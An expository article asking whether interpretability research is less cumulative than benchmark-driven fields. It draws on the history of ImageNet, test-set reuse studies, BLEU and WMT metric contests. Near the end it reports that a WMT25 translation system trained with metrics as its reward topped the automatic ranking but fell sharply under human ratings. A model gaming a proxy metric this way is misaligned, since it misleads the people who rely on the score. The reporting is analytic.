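# Benchmark-driven machine learning fields as a baseline for judging whether interpretability research is cumulative

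## What cumulative research means and why interpretability is compared with benchmark fields

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most current systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs are right. Several fields of machine learning, including image classification and machine translation, measure progress on shared tests called benchmarks, so anyone can look up how this year's best system compares with last year's. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has few such tests. Critics, including some interpretability researchers, say that its results do not build on one another, and they contrast it with the benchmark fields.

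Whether that contrast is fair depends on what shared tests do for the fields that have them and on what "building on one another" means.

### A benchmark, taken apart

Suppose some ecologists want software that identifies a bird's species from a recording of its song. They collect 10,000 recordings, an expert labels each one by species, and they publish 8,000 for training. They keep back the other 2,000 as a *held-out test set*. These recordings aren't used in training, so a program can't score well by memorising them. A program's score is the share of test recordings for which it identifies the correct species. The task, data and scoring rule together make a *benchmark*, and the public table that ranks entries by score is its *leaderboard*. An old program that matches recordings against templates gets 60 percent. This program is the *baseline*, the simpler or older method that a new one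 has to beat.

Definitions of a benchmark vary slightly. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) count the leaderboard as part of the benchmark. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) say that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a research community adopts them as its shared way to compare methods.

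A score on the test set is an estimate of something else. Write $f$ for the program, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th test recording and its label, and $\ell$ for a penalty of 1 when the program is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error on $n$ test recordings is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and it estimates the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the error rate on an endless supply of fresh recordings from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that suffice for this step: the test data are independent of the program, they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. With 2,000 recordings and a score of 72 percent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 2000}$, or about one percentage point. A one-point lead on this leaderboard could easily be luck.

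The ecologists ultimately want to know how many birds of each species live in a wood, and accuracy on recordings is a *proxy metric* for that, meaning a stand-in that is easy to compute. To check the proxy, they could send observers into twenty woods to count birds by sight and compare the program's counts with theirs. The observers' counts are an *external criterion*. If programs with higher test scores also come closer to the observers' counts, the proxy deserves some trust; otherwise, the leaderboard is ranking the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues treat this as a question of construct validity, meaning how well a dataset and its metric represent the task that people use the score to make claims about.

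### What interpretability studies

Anyone with a neural network's weights can read every number in it, but nobody chose those numbers by hand, and reading them explains very little. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides attempts to understand models into three threads. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to follow by design, such as small decision trees. Others try to explain why an existing large network made a particular decision. In the third thread, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the computations inside a network to learn how it solves a whole class of problems.

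The field's main products are saliency maps, probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders. A saliency map colours the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, by how much each influenced the output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out whether it contains some piece of information. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active "features" at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Sparse autoencoders became popular because most neurons that researchers looked at seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made the single neuron, the obvious unit of analysis, less useful than hoped.

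Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. In reverse engineering, one of the two broad approaches they describe, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis.

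The comparison with benchmark fields matters most for testing. Every birdsong recording has a *ground truth*, a known correct answer against which to score an output, but researchers usually have no such answer for the role of a component in a large language model.

### How shared tests became the norm

The benchmark fields also began without shared tests and faced much the same complaint. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, traces the story to John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he criticized speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing the field's attraction for funders to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He called the work "an experience,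 not an experiment" and wrote that its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". They built elaborate systems, he said, which failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite.

In Liberman's reading, Pierce's letter mainly criticised speech researchers for failing to build on past results the way successful scientists and engineers do. The letter discouraged speech research, and over the following decade most American companies and academics either worked only on very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary, or stayed out of the field.

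Jelinek's group at IBM, which he joined in 1972, was an exception. It compared algorithms numerically, using stable training and test data and a scoring rule that a computer could apply. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and required participants to follow the same practice. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government measurement laboratory, to create and maintain the shared datasets, and he graded the programme by performance on them. One early product was TIMIT, which contains about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each and came divided into training and test sets.

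This arrangement, now known as the common task framework, has three parts: public training data, competitors who all attempt the same prediction task, and a referee who scores each entry on data the competitors have not seen. The referee matters as much as the data, because research groups no longer score their own entries.

Many researchers disliked the method at first and complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman credits it with making the field easier to enter and giving researchers common goals. Above all, it produced evidence of gradual progress that a funder could use to defend a budget for decades, even without a successful product. He writes that many small algorithmic improvements accumulated until speech recognition and machine translation were usable "without any major breakthroughs". But he makes this claim in an obituary, where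 writers tend to be generous, and computers became enormously faster over the same period, so we cannot tell from this history alone how much of the gain came from the shared tests.

The practice spread anyway. The organisers of FERET, a face recognition programme that began in 1993, reported that few earlier algorithms had been run on a common database, so informed comparisons were impossible. Computer vision researchers later organised their work around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka call beating the best existing score the "iron rule" of machine learning, the usual way to justify a new algorithm. They also note that the practice has reached the natural sciences, where two of the 2024 Nobel laureates, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, won for protein structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running prediction contest.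 *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) argues for extending the framework across those sciences.

Pierce thought engineers should wait until the science of speech and language was in place, but the common task framework let them go ahead without it. The framework turned each system into an experiment with a measurable result, but it did not explain why the good systems worked well.

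### Three meanings of "cumulative"

Research is cumulative when later work builds on earlier results and gets further because of them. People who compare fields by how cumulative they are tend to conflate three things that can occur without one another.

*Rising scores* means the best result on a fixed shared test improves over time. *Additive gains* means the improvements reported in separate papers hold up when re-tested fairly and add up when combined. *Accumulated explanation* means later work uses, corrects or narrows earlier explanations, and predicts more than they did.

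In the birdsong example, one team adds a noise filter to a program that scores 70 percent and raises the score to 73. Another team enlarges the original program's network and gets 74. If a program with both changes scores 77, the gains are additive. If it scores 74, the filter adds nothing to the larger network. If a week of tuning gets the original program to 73 without the filter, the filter's gain probably came from extra tuning. The top score can keep rising in all of these cases, because more recordings and faster computers help every team. Ornithologists also wouldn't necessarily learn what distinguishes one song from another.

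Across language technology, too, benchmark scores rose for years without an explanation to match. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) think that shared benchmarks have been good for deep neural networks, but write that practice with these networks is "well ahead of the theory". They quote Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, joking about whether the method, which works in practice, also works in theory.

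That need not be permanent. LeCun has argued that theory often follows invention, citing, among other examples, the steam engine, which was in use a century before thermodynamics. The same example shows that explanation can accumulate without a leaderboard, since physicists worked out thermodynamics without one.

Explanation can also fail to accumulate in a field with plenty of data. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* endorses the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1978 complaint that psychological theories come and go with little cumulative progress. In *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, Hedges uses a narrower term, "empirical cumulativeness", for how well repeated studies of the same quantity agree. He proposed comparing this agreement in physics and psychology with a single set of statistical methods. Additive gains and accumulated explanation both require such agreement, but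 it is not enough for either, because a field could consist entirely of repeatable but unrelated findings.

### The argument about the missing filter

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have been debating an argument that uses the comparison with benchmark fields to explain what is wrong with interpretability. According to this argument, mainstream machine learning, unlike most sciences, has public numerical tests with known answers, so researchers drop ideas that score badly. This lets them get useful results despite habits that would be ruinous in other fields, such as quick experiments and thin statistics. Interpretability adopted the same habits, but it has no score for whether someone has understood a network, so mistakes persist.

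The evidence offered is that saliency maps, studies of individual neurons and sparse autoencoders each drew a wave of enthusiasm, then stalled when follow-up work found that much of the apparent insight was noise, easy to fake, or confined to hand-picked cases. The evidence also includes a cautionary example from neuroscience. Researchers applied that field's standard tools to a 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely, and got plausible results that missed how the chip processes information.

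One way to build the missing test is to train networks to contain a known mechanism and check whether interpretability methods find it. Defenders of the argument welcome such work but doubt that it can do for interpretability what benchmarks did for image classification. Researchers cannot be sure which algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, and a network forced to use a particular algorithm may no longer resemble a real one. Instead of a leaderboard, the defenders therefore recommend that researchers ask, before publishing, how a result could be an illusion and which test would expose it.

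Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, reach a similar diagnosis by looking at incentives. They write that mainstream machine learning has a "forcing function" that interpretability lacks, which is that new methods must show gains on established benchmarks. Those benchmarks developed over time, from small images of handwritten digits to ImageNet, while interpretability still has no agreed standards. An interpretability paper can be published for the novelty of its method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. When interpretability researchers do run comparisons, they often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They acknowledge that mainstream machine learning also has poor incentives, and that recent efforts such as the Mechanistic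 Interpretability Benchmark have begun to supply comparisons.

As a remedy, they propose that interpretability should count as successful when its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. Findings meant to change a model's behaviour should also work better than ordinary tools such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. They do not require every paper to meet this standard, and they accept that exploratory work has value.

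The two versions of the argument lead to different recommendations but the same conclusion, that interpretability research is less cumulative than research in the benchmark fields, in large part because it lacks a common test. This conclusion depends on the following premises.

1. In benchmark fields, shared scores expose methods that do not work, and researchers then abandon them.
2. The scores follow what researchers care about closely enough that a higher score is real progress.
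3. The improvements that pass this filter are genuine, and later work can build on them.
4. Interpretability has no comparable test, because the correct explanation of a network's behaviour is usually unknown.
5. Interpretability researchers nevertheless work in the style of the benchmark fields, with fast iteration and few safeguards against fooling themselves.
6. Interpretability results mostly fail to accumulate, so that later work overturns earlier findings more often than it extends them.
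7. The missing test explains this failure better than the alternatives do, such as the youth of the field or the difficulty of its subject.

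## Image classification and the ImageNet test

Image classification is the standard example of a field that made cumulative progress with a benchmark, ImageNet. By 2014 ImageNet held about 14 million photographs labelled with nearly 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's makers began in 2010 using part of the collection. Entrants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, along with unlabelled test images, and learned their scores only when the competition closed. In 2012 the organisers made the task harder by adding 90 dog-breed categories while keeping the total at 1,000.

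Each image has one official label, but many show several objects, so the contest allowed five guesses per image. The *top-5 error* is the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
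| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

The early winners computed hand-designed image features, then trained a simple classifier on them. AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, was a convolutional neural network, which learns small filters from the data and applies them across the whole image. It had 60 million adjustable weights, and its error was almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's. A year later, the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks. Participation grew as results improved, from 35 entries in 2010 to 172 in 2016, according to *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

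A trained person mislabels about 5 percent of images on this task, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so ResNet was the first winner to beat that figure. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, but researchers still use the data. They now mostly report *top-1 accuracy*, which allows a single guess, on the contest's 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that this is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The best model they tested, EVA-02, scored 91.3 percent. They also found that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, so further gains on those labels would mean little.

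### Why reuse should have spoiled the test

If researchers fix $k$ programs before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one score on $n$ test images misses its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

When 10,000 programs are tested on 50,000 images, there is a 95 percent chance that every score is within about 1.1 percentage points of the program's true accuracy. Testing many programs makes the scores only slightly less accurate, provided that nobody uses one program's score to design the next.

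Machine learning researchers do that. A simplified version of the birdsong benchmark shows the danger. Suppose competitors only had to decide whether the bird in each of the 2,000 test recordings is a wren. A competitor submits 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers, and about half score slightly above 50 percent by luck. The competitor then submits the majority vote of those lists, which will be right on roughly 65 percent of the test recordings. On fresh recordings it would be right half the time, since it contains no information about birds. This is *adaptive overfitting*, in which scores reveal information about the test set and later entries come to fit that particular set.

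If thousands of researchers keep whatever changes raise the score, some of the gains will be due to luck, even if nobody cheats. The risk looked especially high for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. It was cheap enough for almost anyone to use, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it. Several models on OpenCodePapers' *image classification on cifar 10* list now score above 99 percent.

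### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this damage by making new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from the same larger collection as the original and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two of them did the labelling, which students had done for the original, and the final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they took photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick out the images that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers hid some original ImageNet images in the grids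 to measure how often workers selected those. They then chose 10,000 new images with a similar spread of selection rates and removed any labelling mistakes they noticed.

Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ its error on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its errors on an unlimited supply of images from the old and new collection processes. The difference $L_S - L_{S'}$ is the sum of three gaps. The adaptivity gap, $L_S - L_D$, is the effect of years of tuning on the old test set, which makes a model's error look lower than it is. The distribution gap, $L_D - L_{D'}$, comes from any systematic difference between the two collections, such as harder photographs in the new one. The generalization gap, $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, comes from random variation in sampling the new images.

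Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the contest. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images it changes a score by only about one point either way.

Adaptive overfitting would leave a recognisable pattern. Later models are the product of more rounds of tuning, so their scores should be more inflated and should fall further. In fact the better models fell slightly less, and their order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ImageNet results, in percent:

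$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, scored 74.2 on the old images, so the line gives $1.11 \times 74.2 - 20.2 = 62.2$ on the new ones. It scored 61.9. For PNASNet, the top model on the old images with 82.9, the line gives 71.8, and it scored 72.2. PNASNet's lead over VGG-19 therefore grew from 8.7 points to 10.3. If the lead had come from tuning to the old test set, it should have shrunk.

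| Model | Old accuracy | Line gives | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The slope was even steeper on CIFAR-10, at 1.69. The best model there lost 3 points, while a method that predates convolutional networks lost 12.5.

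That leaves the distribution gap as the most likely cause, and a further experiment supports this. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that workers had selected more often. When the average selection rate rose from 73 percent in their first new set to 85 percent, the average drop in top-1 accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. At 93 percent, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All three sets contained Flickr photographs that most workers had accepted, yet average scores varied by about 14 points between them, as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

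Reusing the original test set might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, without changing the ranking or the slope. Recht and colleagues say that their experiment can't rule this out. Some of the "harder" images in the new test set may also simply be mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 images have a wrong label, although the original set has labelling errors too.

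### Why the ranking survived

Blum and Hardt (2015) offer one explanation in *The Ladder*, which proposes a scoring rule for competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the competitor sees the old best score. With a margin of one percentage point, the organiser can announce only about a hundred improvements, however many entries arrive, so competitors learn very little about the hidden labels. The coin-flip attack fails because nearly all of its submissions get the same uninformative reply.

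Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best announced score then grows at most in proportion to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. They also suggested that researchers follow a similar rule without meaning to. A paper that fails to beat the best published result gets little attention, so few people build on anything it got right by chance.

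This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. For 10,000 submissions and 50,000 images, the theorem allows an error of roughly ten points, far more than the differences that persisted on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues raise another possibility, that the models are too alike for anyone to find one that suits the test set by accident, because researchers train nearly all of these networks on the same images with similar procedures. They found little evidence to favour either explanation.

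A simple model does show how scores can fall while the order stays put. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every network a skill $s$, and that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Harder images raise $\mu$ and lower everyone's score, but the network with the higher skill stays ahead. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration only. Its main assumption is that a single kind of skill matters, which is reasonable for networks with the same training data and less so for very different systems.

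Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, has since used such results to defend benchmarks in general. In an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and the method worked anyway. He attributes this to benchmarks producing reliable rankings even when the scores mean little outside the dataset. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. The ImageNet ranking also held on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

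Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that ImageNet can show which of two methods is better, but not how often either will be wrong on other photographs. This counts substantially in the benchmark fields' favour in the comparison with interpretability, because discarding weak methods only requires ranking them correctly. Hardt himself expects less of today's language model benchmarks, because developers train those models on different and often unknown text, and a weaker model may have seen more material that resembles the test.

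A version of this problem has begun to affect ImageNet, because researchers now use it to compare networks trained on its images with general-purpose models that can read both text and images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images for 625 of the categories, and the gap between the best general-purpose models and the best specialised ones nearly halved. EVA-02 still came first overall. But it came twelfth of thirteen on images whose single correct label contradicted the original one, presumably because it had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns along with its categories.

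### What built up besides the score

ImageNet's most lasting products were methods. *Academic competitions* (2023), a review, credits the contest with testing and spreading convolutional architectures, efficient training on graphics processors, and residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it and made ResNet possible. Researchers also adopted dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, because both improved ImageNet results. The review doesn't claim that the contest caused these inventions. Faster computers also account for some of the gains.

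The contest also provides some direct evidence of additive gains. In its object detection task, programs had to find and draw a box around every object from a list of 200 categories. A University of Amsterdam team scored 22.6 out of 100 in 2013. The same system scored 26.3 when trained on the following year's larger training set. An improved method raised the score to 32.0 on that data, and adding training images from the classification task raised it to 35.4. These are one team's results, but they separate the effect of better methods from that of more data, which a list of yearly winners can't do. The rebuilt test sets support the wider claim that later classifiers were better than earlier ones, whereas in some other fields fair re-testing erased most of the reported gains.

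Improvements on ImageNet carry over to some tasks but not others. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other datasets, and the order on ImageNet predicted the order elsewhere almost perfectly. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out that all 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. They tried 19 networks on six practical problems, including diseased cassava leaves, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. On four of the six, architectures newer than VGG brought little or no improvement. Among the stronger networks, a gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less on the new task. Some of these tasks still had room for improvement. In grading eye disease, for example, more training data and more varied versions of the images helped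 when newer architectures did not. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) sampled 500 architectures and found that some of the very best on ImageNet did extremely badly on three other datasets.

Robustness improved much less than accuracy. AlexNet lost 12.5 points on the new ImageNet images and PNASNet lost 10.7, so years of work reduced the drop by less than two points. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that small corruptions of an image still cause sharp falls in accuracy.

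The quality of the original labels also limits what ImageNet can measure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new human judgements of the validation images and found that several models' predictions matched these judgements more often than the original labels did. Among the stronger models, gains on the original labels had also become less predictive of gains on the new ones.

Explanations accumulated least. A team could win by lowering the error without showing why its change worked, and researchers still disagree about why the benchmark held up so well. But interpretability played a part in at least one win, in 2013, when Clarifai chose its network architectures with the help of a technique for visualising what a network's layers respond to. The contest scored the resulting networks but had no way to score whether the visualisations correctly showed how they worked.

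## Machine translation and the BLEU score

A competent translator could render the same sentence in dozens of acceptable ways, so a translation can't be checked against a single correct label the way an image classifier's output can. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and researchers who change a system every day want a score within minutes. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, a score that a computer calculates by measuring how much of a machine's translation also appears in a human translation of the same text, called the *reference*. BLEU is a proxy metric, and the field has since built a yearly procedure for checking such metrics against human judgement.

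### How BLEU scores a translation

Suppose the reference translation is "the committee will publish its final report on Friday" and the machine translation is "the committee will publish the report on Friday".

BLEU first counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words in the machine's version that also occur in the reference. Seven of the eight single words match. The second "the" does not count because the reference contains that word only once. This rule, called clipping, stops a system from scoring well by repeating common words.

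| Words in sequence | Sequences in the translation | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |

The four precisions are then combined by a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product:

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{5}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{1/4} = 0.5.$$

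A system could raise its precision by leaving out words that are hard to translate, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. If the translation has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the penalty is 1 when $c > r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. Here the penalty is $e^{1-9/8} \approx 0.88$, and the final score is $0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.44$, which researchers usually write as 44.

The same arithmetic can score a translation with a factual error above a correct paraphrase. "The committee will publish its final report on Monday" scores 86 despite having the wrong day. "The panel is releasing its concluding report this Friday" scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

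Standard BLEU adds up the matches from all sentences in a test set before dividing, so long sentences count for more. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found that averaging the sentence scores correlates better with human ratings. One of the 345 papers they inspected had averaged the scores this way.

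### Scoring the systems, then scoring the scores

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began as a workshop in 2006 and runs a set of contests every year. In the main one, the organisers collect recent texts, pay professional agencies to translate them, and give competitors only the originals. The texts are new each time, so nobody can spend years tuning a system to them, as researchers could with ImageNet. The drawback is that there is no fixed test for tracking the best score over time.

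Automatic metrics and human raters both score the submitted translations. A second contest then reuses those translations and human ratings to test metrics. The organisers rank the submitted metrics by how closely they agree with the human raters.

One way to measure agreement between a metric and human raters is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs of translation systems that both rank in the same order. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the raters' top five systems for English to Russian were, in order, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shy-hunyuan-MT, Wenyiil, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The organisers' automatic ranking, which combined several metrics, put these five in the same order except that Shy-hunyuan-MT came ahead of Gemini. It therefore matched the raters on nine of the ten pairs but had a different winner.

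Pairwise accuracy treats a tiny difference between two systems like a huge one. Since 2024 the organisers have used a softer version. Let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value for the hypothesis that system $i$ is better than system $j$ according to the human ratings, and $p^m_{ij}$ the same according to the metric. For $N$ systems,

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right).$$

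If the ratings clearly favour one system ($p^h = 0.01$) and the metric can't separate the two ($p^m = 0.50$), the metric scores 0.51 for that pair. If the metric clearly favours the wrong system ($p^m = 0.99$), it scores 0.02.

This second contest matters because it checks the metrics against an external criterion, human ratings, like the observers' counts in the birdsong example. Interpretability's measures have mostly lacked such a criterion. By the early 2020s, neural metrics such as COMET, a network trained on past human ratings to predict new ones, agreed with raters better than BLEU did. The official report on the 2022 metrics contest had "Stop using BLEU" in its title.

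### What 769 papers did with BLEU

Most researchers had paid little attention to earlier results of this kind. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers that compared translation systems, all from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these papers, 98.8 percent used BLEU, and 74.3 percent used only BLEU, with no other metric or human evaluation. The share using only BLEU was 82.1 percent in 2019 and 2020.

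Over the same decade, researchers proposed 108 new metrics that claimed to improve on BLEU. 89 percent of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences, except the one that proposed them. The metrics contest was producing better metrics, but authors had little reason to adopt them because readers were familiar with BLEU scores and earlier papers had reported them. Some reviewers also insisted on BLEU. One wrote in 2017 of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave results on a rival metric, METEOR, without BLEU.

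Papers also became less likely to test whether a difference in scores was statistically significant. The share that did peaked at 65 percent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Many authors instead judged a gain by its size, which can badly mislead. Marie and colleagues took the output of a Japanese-to-English system and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score dropped from 25.5 to 18.7 because the repeated tokens greatly increased the number of sequences that had no match. A standard significance test found no difference between the two outputs. The test draws many random samples of the sentences with replacement, and more than a third of those samples leave out the altered sentence, so the two outputs are identical in them.

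Comparisons with scores copied from other papers were also unreliable, because groups did not all calculate BLEU in the same way. Authors rarely made such comparisons before 2015, but nearly 40 percent of papers in 2019 and 2020 included them. BLEU depends on *tokenization*, the rules for splitting text into words and punctuation marks. If a full stop is added to both sentences about the committee, the score is still 44 when the software treats "Friday." as one word, but 53 when it counts the full stop as a separate word.

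Marie and colleagues showed the effect on a real system, Tohoku-AIP-NTT's Japanese-to-English entry at WMT 2020. They applied common processing steps to its output and to the reference before scoring:

| Processing | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5 |
| Punctuation normalised | 25.5 |
| Lowercased | 26.9 |
| Tokenized | 26.7 |
| Tokenized, punctuation normalised | 26.8 |
| The same, with more aggressive tokenization | 27.8 |

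Processing the text raised Tohoku-AIP-NTT's BLEU score by 2.3 points, although the system's translations did not change. Without processing, NiuTrans scored 1.1 points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT, even though human raters had ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first. Marie and colleagues say that most papers would treat such a lead as evidence of a better system.

Matt Post had already released a remedy in 2018 called SacreBLEU. The program does the tokenization itself and prints a line recording its settings, so that scores with identical settings can be compared. Its use was growing by 2020, but many authors who copied scores still didn't use it.

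In 38.5 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020, the authors also made an unfair comparison, crediting a gain to their method although the systems had used different data. When Marie and colleagues dropped training sentences longer than 60 tokens instead of those longer than 120, an English-to-German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. Authors seldom mention this filtering. Of the papers from those two years, 17.4 percent had all of these problems: BLEU alone, copied scores, no SacreBLEU, no significance test and different data.

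Marie and colleagues audited the reported evidence without rerunning the experiments, so many of the improvements may be real. They also noticed that researchers had begun to use stronger baselines than in 2010. Still, the audit weakens the third premise of the argument about interpretability's missing filter, that improvements which pass a benchmark field's test are genuine and that later work can build on them. In machine translation, passing the test often meant reporting a higher score than someone else's, calculated under unknown conditions. Readers usually couldn't tell whether the gains in these papers were additive.

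### Human raters and metrics in 2025 and 2026

Developers now also use metrics inside their systems, to filter training data, to choose among candidate translations, or as a reward during training. A system tuned to a metric in these ways can score higher on it without translating better, a problem BLEU's early users did not have to think about. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025), Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues ranked that year's entries by metrics alone. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to pick their outputs, and said that human ratings would replace it.

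The human ratings changed the result considerably. Professional annotators and other bilingual raters marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it with two metrics as the reward, and the automatic ranking relied partly on close relatives of both.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT: automatic rank | Human rank | Human score | Best human score |
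|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 87.5 (human translation) |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 89.2 (human translation) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 78.5 (human translation) |

In the Arabic contest, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues think that metrics that compare a translation only with its source would probably not detect this, because their input usually doesn't specify the target language.

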